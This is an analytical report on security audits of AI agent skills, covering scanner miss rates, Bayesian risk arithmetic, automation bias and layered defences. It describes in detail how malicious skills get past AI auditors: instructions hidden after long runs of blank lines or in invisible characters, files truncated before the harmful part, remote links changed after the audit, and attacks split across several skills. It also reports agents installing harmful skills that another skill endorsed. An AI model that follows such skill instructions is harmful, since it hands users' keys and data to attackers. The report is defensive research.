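For skills, checking each claim separately works better than deleting the explanations, because the auditor can keep the author's account without trusting it. Suppose city-forecast's SKILL.md stated that the script reads only WEATHER_KEY, saves nothing to disk and sends the key to a relay run by the weather service. The auditor could confirm the first two claims by reading the script, but would have to mark the third as unclear, since the folder doesn't show who owns the address. A good auditor would report this, and the user could look up the service's official address before deciding. An auditor that gave only an overall impression might accept the third claim because the first two were true.

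The check also has to cover what the author left out, because everything the author says about one script can be true while a second script goes unmentioned. A skill's description can help the auditor notice behavior that doesn't belong. The math-calculator skill that Liu and colleagues found offered only arithmetic, which could not explain why it connected to an attacker's machine. Truong-Le and colleagues suggest using evidence from a trial run to assess whether suspicious operations fit a skill's stated purpose. An explanation is most dangerous when it makes the harmful step seem legitimate, as in the skill that uploaded keys to "team shared storage".

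The size of the framing effect is harder to apply to malicious skills. Many vulnerabilities are subtle, such as one missing check in a long function, and a model that is unsure what the code does may rely on the description. The harmful step in a malicious skill is often easier to see. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, language-model auditors recognised most of the attacks they let through but misjudged how serious those attacks were, and a good cover story is designed to influence that judgement.

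Yang and colleagues attributed few of those misses to the auditor mistaking the attack for legitimate behaviour. But explanations in the files may also have contributed to other misses, such as those where the auditor saw no direct harm. None of these studies tested this by giving an auditor the same malicious skill with several different descriptions.

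## Whether the audit sees what the agent will run

Even if an auditor correctly judges every line it reads, its verdict applies only to the text it received at the time of the audit. The agent may later load a file that the auditor never received, a newer version of the skill, or instructions from a website. It may also combine the skill with others that change the skill's effect.

### Files that the auditor cuts short or skips

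When Yang and colleagues ran skill-scanner with a language model, length limits kept 39 of the 66 unrecognised attacks out of the model's input. They made up only about 1.5% of the test's 2,658 audits of malicious skills, but attackers choose how long their files are, and those who know the limit could cause such misses far more often.

Trail of Bits got a malicious skill past one of ClawHub's scanners, which uses GPT-5.5 by default, because the scanner's software truncated a long file before the harmful part.

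skill-scanner's rule for blocking skills it has analysed too little of evidently did not apply in the 39 cases, perhaps because the static rules had read the text that the model had not. An auditor therefore needs to keep a separate record of what the model read.

Auditors also skip files they cannot read as text. The skill omnicogg, which escaped SkillSpector because its README file was too large, also got past ClawHub's own scanner. That scanner ignored the file because some of its contents were not valid text. Yang and colleagues mention images and bundled AI models as other places where detectors may overlook an attack.

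The simplest remedy is to refuse formats that the auditor cannot read, as ClawHub does with archives and compiled programs. But some skills need images, and the rule does nothing about attacks in plain text. VirusTotal classified 6,637 of the 35,878 skills in its October 2026 analysis as malicious, and 62% of those contained no malicious code, only instructions in ordinary language. (The share of malicious skills, 18.5%, is not an estimate for hubs, because the skills came from submissions to VirusTotal.)

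In most of the malicious skills, anyone who opened the files could see the attack. VirusTotal found only 90 (1.4%) that hid it from human readers. Of these, 56 had the instruction after a long run of blank lines, 28 had it in an HTML comment and six used invisible characters. One skill for writing sales emails appeared to end normally, but its last line, 672 blank lines further down, had the agent send a copy of every email to an outside address. A language model receives the raw text, so it can read most such instructions unless the software cuts the file short first.

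VirusTotal advises people to read the raw file to the end. It also recommends that auditing software remove certain invisible characters and shorten runs of blank lines before scanning. Software that does this should report what it removed, because the removed characters can contain instructions that remain in the agent's copy. In one skill, 888 invisible characters encoded an instruction, and removing them would delete that instruction only from the auditor's copy.

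If an auditor has read only part of a skill and must either pass or block it, passing it creates false assurance, while blocking it may penalise an honest author. Yang and colleagues traced some false alarms to incomplete inspection, and most of these came from skill-vetter, which flagged skills when code was missing or inaccessible.

An audit could return a third result, "incomplete", with a list of the files it didn't read, so that a person knows what is left to check. The label doesn't help if nobody checks those files and the hub publishes the skill as if it had passed.

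### A link whose contents changed after the audit

In June 2026, the security company AIR demonstrated how an attack can stay outside the audited files. It built a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to design a web page for the user's brand, and promoted it through a skill marketplace and an Instagram advertisement. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked the skill safe. AIR then changed the content behind a link in the skill. The new content was deliberately harmless and collected only the user's email address, but a criminal could have used the same link to have agents install malware.

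AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. The Hacker News (2026) points out that these figures come from AIR alone. AIR sells a product that guards against such skills.

The skill's file was still on GitHub in September, when Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, reconstructed what a reviewer could have seen. The file contained no download command or suspicious code. Its setup section directed the agent to online documentation for Stitch, Google's design tool, and told it to treat that documentation as authoritative, install the software if it was missing and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe notes that an honest author might write the same instructions for a new tool. The only thing wrong was the documentation's address, which contained the product's name but belonged to AIR, not Google.

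Hoppe thinks that only someone who already knew Google's address could have noticed the difference. That seems too pessimistic, because a reviewer could have found it by looking up the official address, as with city-forecast's relay. But an auditor confined to the folder cannot look up the address, and reviewers may not check a link that looks like ordinary documentation. Even if the address is genuine, its owner can change the page after the audit.

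AIR's researchers counted more than 17,800 public add-ons for AI agents that took instructions from unverified outside sources, according to SiliconANGLE. Such a skill may have an honest author. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* reports that AIR found 925 skills relying on dead links and registered those links. Sequoia, an investor in AIR, says this gave AIR control of roughly 134,000 agents. That control covers only what the agents receive from the links, and the harm depends on what the agents then do. No independent source has confirmed these counts, but the weakness is real because whoever owns a link can change what agents receive without changing the skill.

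An auditor should treat remote instructions as unaudited, even if it opens the page during the audit. Doing so may expose an attack already there, but the page could change an hour later. The auditor can list every outside page or package that the skill has the agent read or install, and state that the verdict doesn't cover them. The Hacker News advises users to assume that any instructions an agent fetches will run with all of the agent's access.

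If a skill links to a setup guide, a reviewer can copy the guide's text into the skill's folder, audit the copy and delete the link. The copy will eventually go out of date, and the agent might then search the web for a newer version. Copying also doesn't work for skills that must read live web pages.

### Skills altered after publication

Attackers can also wait until a skill is popular and then change the skill itself. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* (August 2026) describes a campaign against users of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. On July 2, the attacker copied Paperclip's code, including its legitimate skills, into a GitHub repository with a very similar name. By July 5, the copied skills were gaining installations on skills.sh.

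The attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository on July 6, but the skills themselves stayed harmless until July 11, when the attacker added a setup guide with a command to download and run a program that stole passwords and keys. Before then, an audit of only the skills' files would have been right to find nothing wrong. Comparing the skills with the surrounding project, as Holzbauer and colleagues did with the skills they studied, might have exposed the malicious code five days earlier, but only if the auditor opened the right file.

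Even after July 11, the main skill files described ordinary tasks. The harmful command was in the setup guide, which the agent opened only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. The program was on the attacker's server, where the attacker could replace it without changing the skills.

This was the family of skills with 1.7 million downloads. Zenity Labs warns that the figure is not a count of users, and the number of victims is unknown.

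The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI in July. Researchers identified one in less than two hours and the other within an hour, but the altered skills stayed up for three weeks. This was probably because people were watching new PyPI packages more closely than changes to existing skills. The packages contained much the same password-stealing program, so they were probably no easier to recognise as malicious.

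### Approving exact files and auditing every update

Pinning a skill to one version guards against later changes. To check that the files are the approved ones, reviewers can use a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash. Someone approving city-forecast would record the hash of every file in its folder, and the installer would reject the skill if any file was new, missing or different. Before Yang and colleagues rescanned six skills to check their copy of ClawHub's scanner, they compared each file's hash with ClawHub's record to make sure they had the same files.

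A company that had approved the copied Paperclip skills by hash on July 5 would have kept the harmless versions, provided the hash covered the whole folder, because the harmful command was not in SKILL.md. If the company had approved them by name, its next update after July 11 would have brought in the malicious setup guide.

Blocking files with known malicious hashes is much weaker than allowing only files with approved hashes. VirusTotal (2026) describes a plug-in for agents that can block files, but only those whose exact hashes VirusTotal has already flagged. If an attacker changes one character of a flagged file, its hash no longer matches and the plug-in lets it through, whereas a list of approved hashes would reject it. By default, the plug-in also lets the agent continue when it cannot reach VirusTotal.

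Like pinning, a hash does not make a malicious skill safe. It would not have helped against AIR's skill, because the skill's own files did not have to change.

Each update should go through a new audit before anyone installs it. Running the audit takes little effort, but dealing with false alarms takes time. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how Workloft, a small firm, used SkillSpector's static rules to scan 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. The scan produced 276 high or critical findings. None revealed malicious content, and 269 were wrong.

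Workloft now scans every skill before installing it and rescans the whole collection each night. The nightly scan reports only findings that nobody has reviewed, so staff don't have to dismiss the same 276 every morning. But a reviewed finding may need another look if the surrounding files have changed. The scan also missed one of ten malicious skills that the firm planted as a test.

An auditor that reads only the lines changed in an update could miss an attack that combines them with older code, so it should read the whole skill again. If a hub releases updates before auditing them, users may install a malicious version before the next scan.

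Detecting the attack later does not remove the copies already on people's computers. Vercel and Microsoft took down the copied Paperclip skills within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report, but TechRadar notes that users still had to delete their own copies by hand. Deleting a skill may not be enough, because VirusTotal found skills that write instructions into an agent's memory files, where they can keep influencing the agent after the user removes the skill. VirusTotal recommends that agents ask for explicit approval before a skill changes those files.

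### Skills that are harmful only together

Suppose one skill backs up customer records to a shared folder, and another publishes everything in that folder on a website. Each matches its description, and an auditor could reasonably pass both. An agent that uses the two together could publish the customer records, even though neither author intended harm.

Attackers can also do this deliberately. Yang and colleagues cite three papers on attacks split across several skills so that each skill passes a scanner on its own. SnipVote's *Skill cascading attacks evade agent scanners across 213 test cases* (2026), an AI-written summary of another paper, mentions 213 confirmed cases on agents including Claude Code and Codex. This is evidence that such attacks are possible, but the summary doesn't give the number of attempts needed to calculate a success rate.

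The Paperclip campaign used a simpler version of the idea. Several of the copied skills directed the agent to another skill, which pointed to the malicious setup guide. An auditor that read only the first skill would not have found the command.

An agent is especially exposed if it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send information out. *State of AI Agent Security* (2026) reports that the security company Firmis Labs scanned 40,059 skills and found only 27 that combined all three. Counting these combinations within single skills understates the risk, because a user can give one agent all three abilities by installing several ordinary skills, and a coding agent may have them before the user installs any.

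The control for this risk is to audit a new skill together with those already installed, and to repeat the audit whenever the set changes. An auditor cannot examine every combination separately, because even 20 skills form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. It would have to concentrate on the skills that handle secrets, fetch outside content or send data. A runtime auditor that tests one skill at a time would also miss risks that arise only when skills are combined.

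Installing fewer skills makes the audit easier. Users can also keep private data and untrusted web content in separate agents, although some tasks need both.

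## What a clean verdict tells the person installing

People installing a skill see a word such as "safe", "clean" or "passed", but rarely how much of the skill the auditor read or how often that auditor is wrong. Yang and colleagues conclude that today's detectors give meaningful protection, while Trail of Bits says they don't work. A clean verdict can be real evidence and still leave people more confident than they should be, and how much confidence it deserves is partly a matter of arithmetic.

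### How far a clean verdict lowers the risk

Suppose a hub has 10 malicious skills and 1,000 benign ones. The odds that a randomly chosen skill is malicious are 1 to 100. An audit then removes skills from both groups. The share of malicious skills that remains is the miss rate, and the share of benign skills that remains is one minus the false-positive rate. The new odds are therefore:

odds after a clean verdict = odds before × miss rate ÷ (1 − false-positive rate)

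This is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, which gives a realistic base rate of about 1 in 627. In the comparison of six detectors, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had a recall of 93.0% and a false-positive rate of 6.3%. At those rates, a clean verdict multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by 0.07 ÷ 0.937, or about 0.075, and the risk falls to about 1 in 8,400.

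The second row of the table uses the results of GPT-5.5 on skills from unfamiliar sources, as measured by Huang and colleagues.

| Recall and false-positive rate | Malicious skills passed | Risk after a clean verdict | Benign skills blocked | Share of blocked skills that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93.0% and 6.3% | 11 | 1 in 8,400 | 6,188 | 2.3% |
| 42.8% and 0.9% | 90 | 1 in 1,100 | 884 | 7.1% |

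GPT-5.5 raised far fewer false alarms, so its warnings are more likely to be correct. But it misses more than half of the attacks, so its clean verdict reduces the risk by less than half. Anyone relying on a clean verdict therefore needs to know the miss rate first, because a low false-positive rate makes an auditor more pleasant to use but makes a clean verdict only slightly more reliable.

Someone who installed 20 random skills from this collection would have about a 1 in 32 chance of getting at least one malicious skill. If the better auditor had passed all 20, the chance would be about 1 in 420. Auditing greatly reduces the risk for a few cents, but some people would still find a 1 in 420 chance too high for a computer that holds their bank passwords.

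By the same figures, a blocked skill is probably harmless. The better auditor blocks 146 malicious skills and 6,188 benign ones, so a reviewer would examine about 43 blocked skills for each malicious one found. Its precision was far higher in the benchmark, where most skills were malicious.

### When the attacker has prepared for the audit

The calculation assumes that the auditor misses the same share of attacks on the hub as it did in the benchmark. If every attacker could get past it, as Trail of Bits did with the scanners it tried, the miss rate would be 100%, and a clean verdict would multiply the odds by 1 ÷ 0.937. The risk would rise slightly, from 1 in 627 to about 1 in 590, because the audit would remove some benign skills and no malicious ones.

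Most attackers probably don't prepare this carefully. The table shows what happens if some do and the auditor catches 93% of the rest.

| Share of malicious skills prepared to pass | Risk after a clean verdict |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8,400 |
| One in ten | 1 in 3,600 |
| Half | 1 in 1,100 |
| All | 1 in 590 |

Even a minority of careful attackers removes much of the audit's benefit, and they account for most of the malicious skills that pass. If one in ten of the 157 malicious skills is written to evade the auditor, those 16 or so are sure to pass, along with about 10 of the other 141. A clean verdict therefore protects well against copied and careless attacks but poorly against someone who has studied the auditor.

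### What the calculation leaves out

The base rate includes only confirmed cases. Liu and colleagues presumed that the 94,093 skills matching no suspicious pattern were benign. Other counts also leave out unconfirmed cases. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 confirmed malicious skills, mostly from ClawHub, but its researchers didn't have time to review everything their detectors flagged. They also counted copies separately, which raises the total.

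*MalSkills* (2026) describes a later search of roughly 150,000 skills from seven hubs. The researchers reviewed 620 flagged skills and confirmed 400 as malicious, a base rate of about 0.27%. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three hubs that already ran security checks: ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory. If a hub removes the skills its audit blocks, those still listed have already passed. A user who repeats the same audit learns much less than the formula suggests, because the remaining attacks are the ones the audit tends to miss.

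During a campaign, the base rate can be much higher. Ou and colleagues cite Cisco's statement that the ClawHavoc skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub, though Koi's February count suggests a figure closer to 8%. At 20%, a skill that the better auditor judged clean would still have about a 1 in 55 chance of being malicious. That is about 150 times the risk in the first example, although the person installing would see the same verdict on the page. Warnings would be far more reliable, since about 79% of blocked skills would be malicious.

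These figures also treat every skill as equally likely to be installed. Attackers promote their skills and copy popular ones, so the risk per installation may be higher than the risk per listed skill.

Yang and colleagues left risky and suspicious skills out of the benchmark's accuracy figures, but the calculation here counts them all as benign. An auditor would probably block more of them than of the clearly harmless ones. If it blocked 35% of all non-malicious skills, the risk after a clean verdict would rise modestly, from about 1 in 8,400 to about 1 in 5,800, but only about 0.4% of blocked skills would be malicious. No version of this calculation covers the harm that a careless skill can do after passing.

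### Warnings on nearly half of a hub's skills

ClawHub's published audits suggest that its users face a similar situation. Yang and colleagues collected reports from two auditors, each of which had covered more than 83,000 skills.

| Share of ClawHub skills with | SkillSpector | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| A finding rated low or above | 91.4% | 55.2% |
| A finding rated high or above | 50.4% | 28.0% |

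SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub. Even if those included every malicious skill, a skill with a warning would be only about 2.2 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random (1 ÷ 0.458), whatever the base rate. A user who obeyed every warning would give up nearly half of the hub.

Two small tests examined serious warnings. At Workloft, none of the 276 serious findings revealed anything malicious. Yet Alfred and Bob's rule of blocking any skill with such a finding would have stopped 41 of the 107 benign items they scanned, so they treat a block as a request for human review. Blocking by SkillSpector's own score would have stopped fewer items but let through four of the ten malicious skills they planted, compared with one under their rule.

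The website ramimac.me describes an examination of the 35 skills that eight scanners flagged most. An AI agent compared the findings with each SKILL.md and judged none malicious. In most cases, the scanner had detected a real pattern with a legitimate purpose. Both tests used only static rules, and a language model might have dismissed many of these alarms. But ClawHub's users still see the published reports with all their warnings.

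Professional programmers also find such warnings hard to use. In *Closing the Gap*, Sivaraman, Saldivar and colleagues (2025) watched 17 of them try an AI vulnerability detector on code they owned. The tool had done well on benchmarks. It raised 170 alerts on the programmers' 24 projects, and the researchers concluded that false alarms made it impractical for everyday work. Only 18% of the alerts were useful without significant problems, according to a summary of the results in a later study, *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026).

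False alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid even when it is right, a problem researchers call disuse. Someone installing skills might then click through the warning on the one dangerous skill in 43.

Permission requests, which ask for approval but don't give a verdict, show a similar pattern. Anthropic's testers grew less careful with them as a session went on. But Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully because plans come less often and describe something they care about. If so, a hub's warnings might get more attention if they were rare and specific than if they covered nearly everything.

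### How people act on automated verdicts

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and discount information that contradicts it. Liu and Gao distinguish two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, someone follows bad advice, for example by deleting a useful skill because of a false alarm. In an error of omission, someone overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. A clean verdict can lead to errors of omission, because a person who would have noticed an odd web address in SKILL.md may never open the file.

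The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in aviation, monitoring tasks and AI-assisted medical diagnosis. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Automation bias isn't universal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that didn't find it all tested experts on tasks that fit their work, and studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker effects, if any. A security engineer who reviews skills for a living may therefore resist a wrong verdict fairly well. Someone who wants a recipe planner and has never read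 a shell script has a stake in the outcome but little means of questioning the verdict.

Computer security research is more directly relevant, though it concerns ordinary code rather than skills. *Helpful or Harmful?* describes an experiment in which 76 people used a version of ChatGPT rigged to recommend MD5, a method long known to be insecure. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompt stopped participants from relying on it too much. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers with AI help reported more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and suggests that the help may draw attention to whatever is easiest to find.

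Security analysts worry about this too. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), they ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater concern than the models' tendency to make things up. They pointed out that a person can check and discard a false alarm, while a missed attack does far more harm. One argued for tuning models to raise more false alarms. That makes sense for a team whose job is to read alerts, but not for a hub that already warns about half of its skills. The study also recorded only the analysts' opinions and didn't measure how often they accepted wrong verdicts.

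Some people lean towards distrusting AI instead. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) reports an experiment in which 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between fixes for security flaws. When participants learned that a language model had written the fix they had picked, they switched to the human-made one regardless of technical merit. But they were judging code they knew an AI had written. People may not recognize a badge on a skill's page as an AI's opinion, especially if it carries the name of a well-known security company.

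Liu and Gao also review ways to reduce over-reliance. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation helps. Explanations can increase over-reliance, except where checking the machine's answer is much easier than doing the whole task. This suggests that people reviewing a skill should write down which secrets it reads and which addresses it contacts before they open the audit. It also suggests that the audit should point to a specific line in a file, which the reader can check in seconds, rather than offer a paragraph of general reassurance.

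### Whether a clean badge raises installations

No published study appears to have tested whether a clean badge makes people install more skills, or read them less carefully first. This matters because an audit could reduce the risk of each installation and still do harm overall if it led people to install many more strangers' skills. At the 1 in 8,400 risk in the first example, they would have to install about 13 times as many to cancel the benefit. With GPT-5.5's results on unfamiliar sources, installing fewer than twice as many would cancel it. A hub could measure the effect by showing the badge to a random half of its visitors and comparing what the two halves install.

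The closest evidence is about AI agents. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* that agents running on most of the models they tested usually installed a harmful skill after another skill had endorsed it as secure.

Agents seldom look for such evidence themselves. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) asked assistants to install research software. In most trials, the software's folders contained signs of its origin, such as digital signatures. The assistants opened any of these signs in only 9 of 1,920 trials, and they never ran a command to verify one. In a smaller test with leading models, the most capable one verified nothing. Requiring approval before each command made no difference. Shan concludes that the program running the assistant has to do the checking. Signatures are not audit verdicts, but a caveat on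 a hub's web page is unlikely to help if the installing agent never opens the page.

Some tools already use a clean verdict in place of human review. For example, a skill on skills.sh called safe-skill-install has an optional mode that installs other skills automatically if a scan reports nothing of medium severity or above. Its author leaves the mode off by default and warns that attackers can evade the scanner.

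*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), a guide for people who can't assess code, recommends installing skill-vetter and compares it to an airport security gate. Both catch common threats, but passengers stop thinking about security once they are through the gate, and the guide's readers are the people least able to notice what skill-vetter missed.

### "Safe", "no findings" and a list of what was inspected

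No audit can establish that a skill is safe, even if a scanner labels it that way. The documentation for Cisco's scanner warns "No findings ≠ no risk", and Cisco's *FAQ* says that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe. But these warnings don't reach a program that checks only the scanner's "is_safe" label. ClawHub's *Cisco AI Skill Scanner*, a skill that runs the same scanner, also labels a clean result "SAFE (0 findings)" and tells authors to go ahead and publish, and it gives the caveat only later, in the notes.

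NVIDIA has the same inconsistency in its guidance for people who publish skills. It recommends scanning as one of several checks before release but also says that scanning "determines whether a skill is safe to ship".

"No findings" is more accurate than "safe", because it describes the audit's result instead of the skill. But it leaves out what the auditor checked, so readers can easily take it to mean the same thing. The skill directory Tessl lists the skills Cisco uses to test its scanner. One of them, calendar-sync-helper, is in a folder for data exfiltration (stealing data by sending it elsewhere), so it is probably a deliberate example of an attack. Tessl marks it "Passed", with the explanation "No findings from the security scan", which gives readers no reason to check where the calendar data goes.

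A third kind of verdict lists what the auditor inspected and what it did not. Some of ClawHub's audits come close to this. ClawHub's *Skill Scan* assesses a skill that is itself a scanner, and states that the review covered SKILL.md, the listing's metadata, the installation details and the results of static rules, but that ClawHub did not run the skill. The audit also notes that the scanner, according to its own documentation, wrongly scores three kinds of threat as low risk, yet its instructions treat a low score as permission to proceed. ClawHub tells users not to take a low score as a guarantee.

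Even a verdict that lists missing files can put the reassurance first. ClawHub's *Skill Assessment* concludes that a skill "appears safe to install from a security perspective", then explains that the folder holds only two files and that the scripts mentioned in the skill's documentation are absent. Their absence is evidence of neither malice nor safety. The explanation is more useful than the conclusion, because the clean verdict won't apply to those scripts if the skill's author adds them later.

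NVIDIA attaches a fuller record to the skills it verifies. Each has a "skill card" that lists its owner, the software it needs, its known limitations and its verification status. A digital signature lets users check that nobody has changed the files. This works for a company describing its own products. On an open hub, an attacker would write most of the card for a malicious skill, so the auditor would have to fill in the important parts.

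For city-forecast, the weather skill that sends a key to an unfamiliar server, the three wordings might look like this.

| Wording | What the user would read |
|---|---|
| "Safe" | This skill is safe to install. |
| "No findings" | The scan found no known threats. |
| Inspected and not inspected | We read both files in version 1.2 and found no instructions to hide anything from you. The script sends your weather key to forecast-relay.example. We could not identify who runs that server, and we did not run the script. |

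The auditor could have given the first two if it had accepted the login as routine. Only the third gives the user something to check, and it ties the verdict to one version. A hub could add the auditor's miss rate on recent skills, which users need for the odds calculation.

The third wording is longer, so people may skip it. Nobody seems to have tested these wordings on people choosing skills, and the experiment with MD5 gives little reason to think a caveat under a green badge would help much. When the auditor has skipped a file or could not identify a server that receives a secret, it would be safer to show that fact in place of the badge.

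## How audits, isolation and human review combine

An audit, a human reviewer and a sandbox each let some attacks through. People combine these layers in the hope that one will stop what another misses. Whether that happens depends on how good each layer is and whether the layers fail on the same skills.

### Two chances and a loss

The average cost of installing a skill from a hub, known as the expected loss, is a product of three numbers:

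expected loss = chance that the skill is malicious × chance that a malicious skill does harm × size of the loss

Source checks, audits, human review and trial runs before installation all lower the chance that a malicious skill gets installed. Isolation in everyday use lowers the chance that it does harm once installed, because it limits what the skill can reach. Users can also reduce the loss if harm does occur, for example by giving the agent a key with a low spending limit or keeping backups where it can't delete them.

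Suppose a successful attack costs $10,000 and isolation stops four in five attacks (both figures are invented). From the previous section, the chance that a skill is malicious is 1 in 627 for a random skill and 1 in 8,400 after a clean verdict from skill-vetter with Qwen3.6.

| Protection | Expected loss per installed skill |
|---|---|
| None | $15.95 |
| Isolation only | $3.19 |
| Audit only | $1.19 |
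| Audit and isolation | $0.24 |

Turning off isolation because the audit was clean raises the expected loss fivefold, from 24 cents to $1.19. Isolation matters even more if attackers have learned to get past the auditor, because the risk after a clean verdict is then about 1 in 590. At that risk, the expected loss is about $17 without isolation and $3.40 with it.

Isolation may work less well against malicious skills that passed the audit than against malicious skills in general, a difference the table leaves out. The email skill that added a hidden recipient used only access that an email skill needs, so it could get past both layers. If isolation stopped only three in ten of the attacks that passed the audit, the expected loss with both layers would be 83 cents.

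### When two checks miss the same skills

Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed 7% of malicious skills in the main comparison by Yang and colleagues. SkillDetonate, which watches a skill run in a sandbox, missed 13% of the real malicious skills tested in *Cloak and Detonate*. If a hub blocks any skill that either one flags, the share of malicious skills that gets through is 7% multiplied by the share of Skill-vetter's misses that SkillDetonate also misses.

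If the audit and the runtime check make errors independently, the runtime check misses 13% of the malicious skills that the audit missed, so about 0.9% of malicious skills pass both (0.07 × 0.13). If the runtime check fails on every skill that the audit missed, it adds nothing and the full 7% get through. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found, one or two would get through in the first case and 11 in the second. The two miss rates come from different test sets, so we can't use them to tell where in this range the actual share falls.

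False alarms add up, because each check wrongly blocks some harmless skills that others would pass. Skill-vetter blocked 6.3% of harmless skills and SkillDetonate about 2%, each in its own benchmark. If those errors are independent, a hub that uses both would block 1 − (0.937 × 0.98), or 8.2%, of harmless skills. In Liu and colleagues' collection, that would be about 8,000 harmless skills, up from about 6,200 with Skill-vetter alone. A hub that used five independent checks, each wrongly blocking 6%, would block 27%, so a hub cannot keep adding checks without driving away honest authors.

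The hub could instead block a skill only if both checks flag it. False alarms would fall to 0.13%, but 19% of malicious skills would pass, because an attacker would need to get past only one check. Letting a person overrule the audit has a similar effect. If a reviewer wrongly clears one in ten of the attacks the audit caught, recall falls from 93% to 84%.

### How often two models missed the same attack

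Huang and colleagues published enough detail to test whether two models' errors are independent. They ran GPT-5.5 and five separately trained versions of SkillScreen, their small fine-tuned model, on 1,500 malicious skills. GPT-5.5 missed 419 (27.9%), and 42 got past all five versions of SkillScreen. GPT-5.5 missed 33 of those 42, compared with about 12 expected if the errors were independent.

The 42 skills that all five versions missed are an extreme group, because they are probably hard for any model. But the pattern also holds for the 87 skills that at least one version missed. GPT-5.5 missed 73 of those, compared with an expected 24 or so.

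Some of the 42 may not be errors. Several describe ordinary tools, such as an icon generator and a guide to blockchains, and have no clear sign of an attack in SKILL.md, the only file either model read. Their labels may be wrong or may be based on code in another file. But this would explain the whole excess only if it applied to about 30 of the 33 shared misses. Others among the 42 had plainly suspicious instructions. One email skill claimed authority over all the user's mail and set hidden recipients, and a Japanese skill routed every question through its own background script.

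A second model can still help a great deal if the first one is weak. Every version of SkillScreen caught 346 of the 419 skills that GPT-5.5 missed. Huang and colleagues found that adding GPT-5.5 to SkillScreen did not help much when SkillScreen's threshold was set low enough to catch about 99% of attacks.

| Blocking rule | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 flags the skill | 72.1% | 0.7% |
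| SkillScreen flags the skill | 98.9% | 21.4% |
| Both flag the skill | 71.8% | 0.6% |
| Either flags the skill | 99.2% | 21.5% |

Each combination did almost exactly as well as one of the models alone. Adding GPT-5.5 to SkillScreen caught about four more of the 1,500 malicious skills. The "either" rule flags a skill if at least one model flags it, and the "both" rule flags it only if both models do. These rules suit different purposes. If 1% of a hub's skills were malicious, about 4% of the skills flagged under the "either" rule would be malicious, compared with about 55% under the "both" rule.

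Studies of other tasks have found the same kind of overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent judges of that quality. Overall, the panel did no better than its best member.

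Kohli's models are mostly older, and people often disagree about such sentences, so the exact figure may not carry over to skills. But a better model may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture.

### Why a sandbox adds more than a second model

Two models that read the same text lack the same information. If the software cuts a file short or leaves out the scripts, neither model can find an attack there, however different their training. Both also read the same misleading descriptions. Huang and colleagues rewrote 200 malicious skills so that the commands were in a separate script and SKILL.md no longer described what those commands did. SkillScreen's recall fell from 96.6% to 67.5%. A second model reading only SKILL.md would have lacked the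 same evidence.

A sandbox runs the script wherever it is stored. A persuasive comment in the file doesn't affect a check that records only whether a marked key reached an unfamiliar server. A sandbox can miss an attack if the agent refuses the malicious step or the attack needs a working account, but an auditor reading the text may catch those cases. These differences are a good reason to expect an audit and a sandbox run to miss fewer of the same attacks than two audits would, though this is an inference from how the methods work, not a measurement.

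Some attacks get past both a scan and a trial run. The web page that AIR linked from its test skill was harmless until after the scans, so a trial run at that time would have found nothing either. The two checks also share errors if the runtime check relies on a model's reading of the skill, as SkillSentry does when it chooses what to test.

### What a human reviewer adds

The best recent evidence on whether people and models miss the same problems comes from ordinary programming. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 changes to open-source software that had introduced known bugs. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the projects accepted the changes, and people found the rest only afterwards. The researchers then had AI agents review the original changes and counted a bug as caught if it was among the agent's top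 five comments.

The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that reviewers had missed and people found later. The agent's errors overlap somewhat with the reviewers', since it did worse on the bugs they had missed, but each caught many bugs that the other missed. All of these bugs were accidental rather than written to deceive a reviewer.

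Adding more AI reviews helped less. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol review each change three times and merged the results, which raised the share of bugs caught by about 3.5 percentage points. Using three different models raised it by about 2.5 points. Both approaches cost about three and a half times as much. Yang, He and colleagues recommend that a person keep the final decision on any change with serious consequences.

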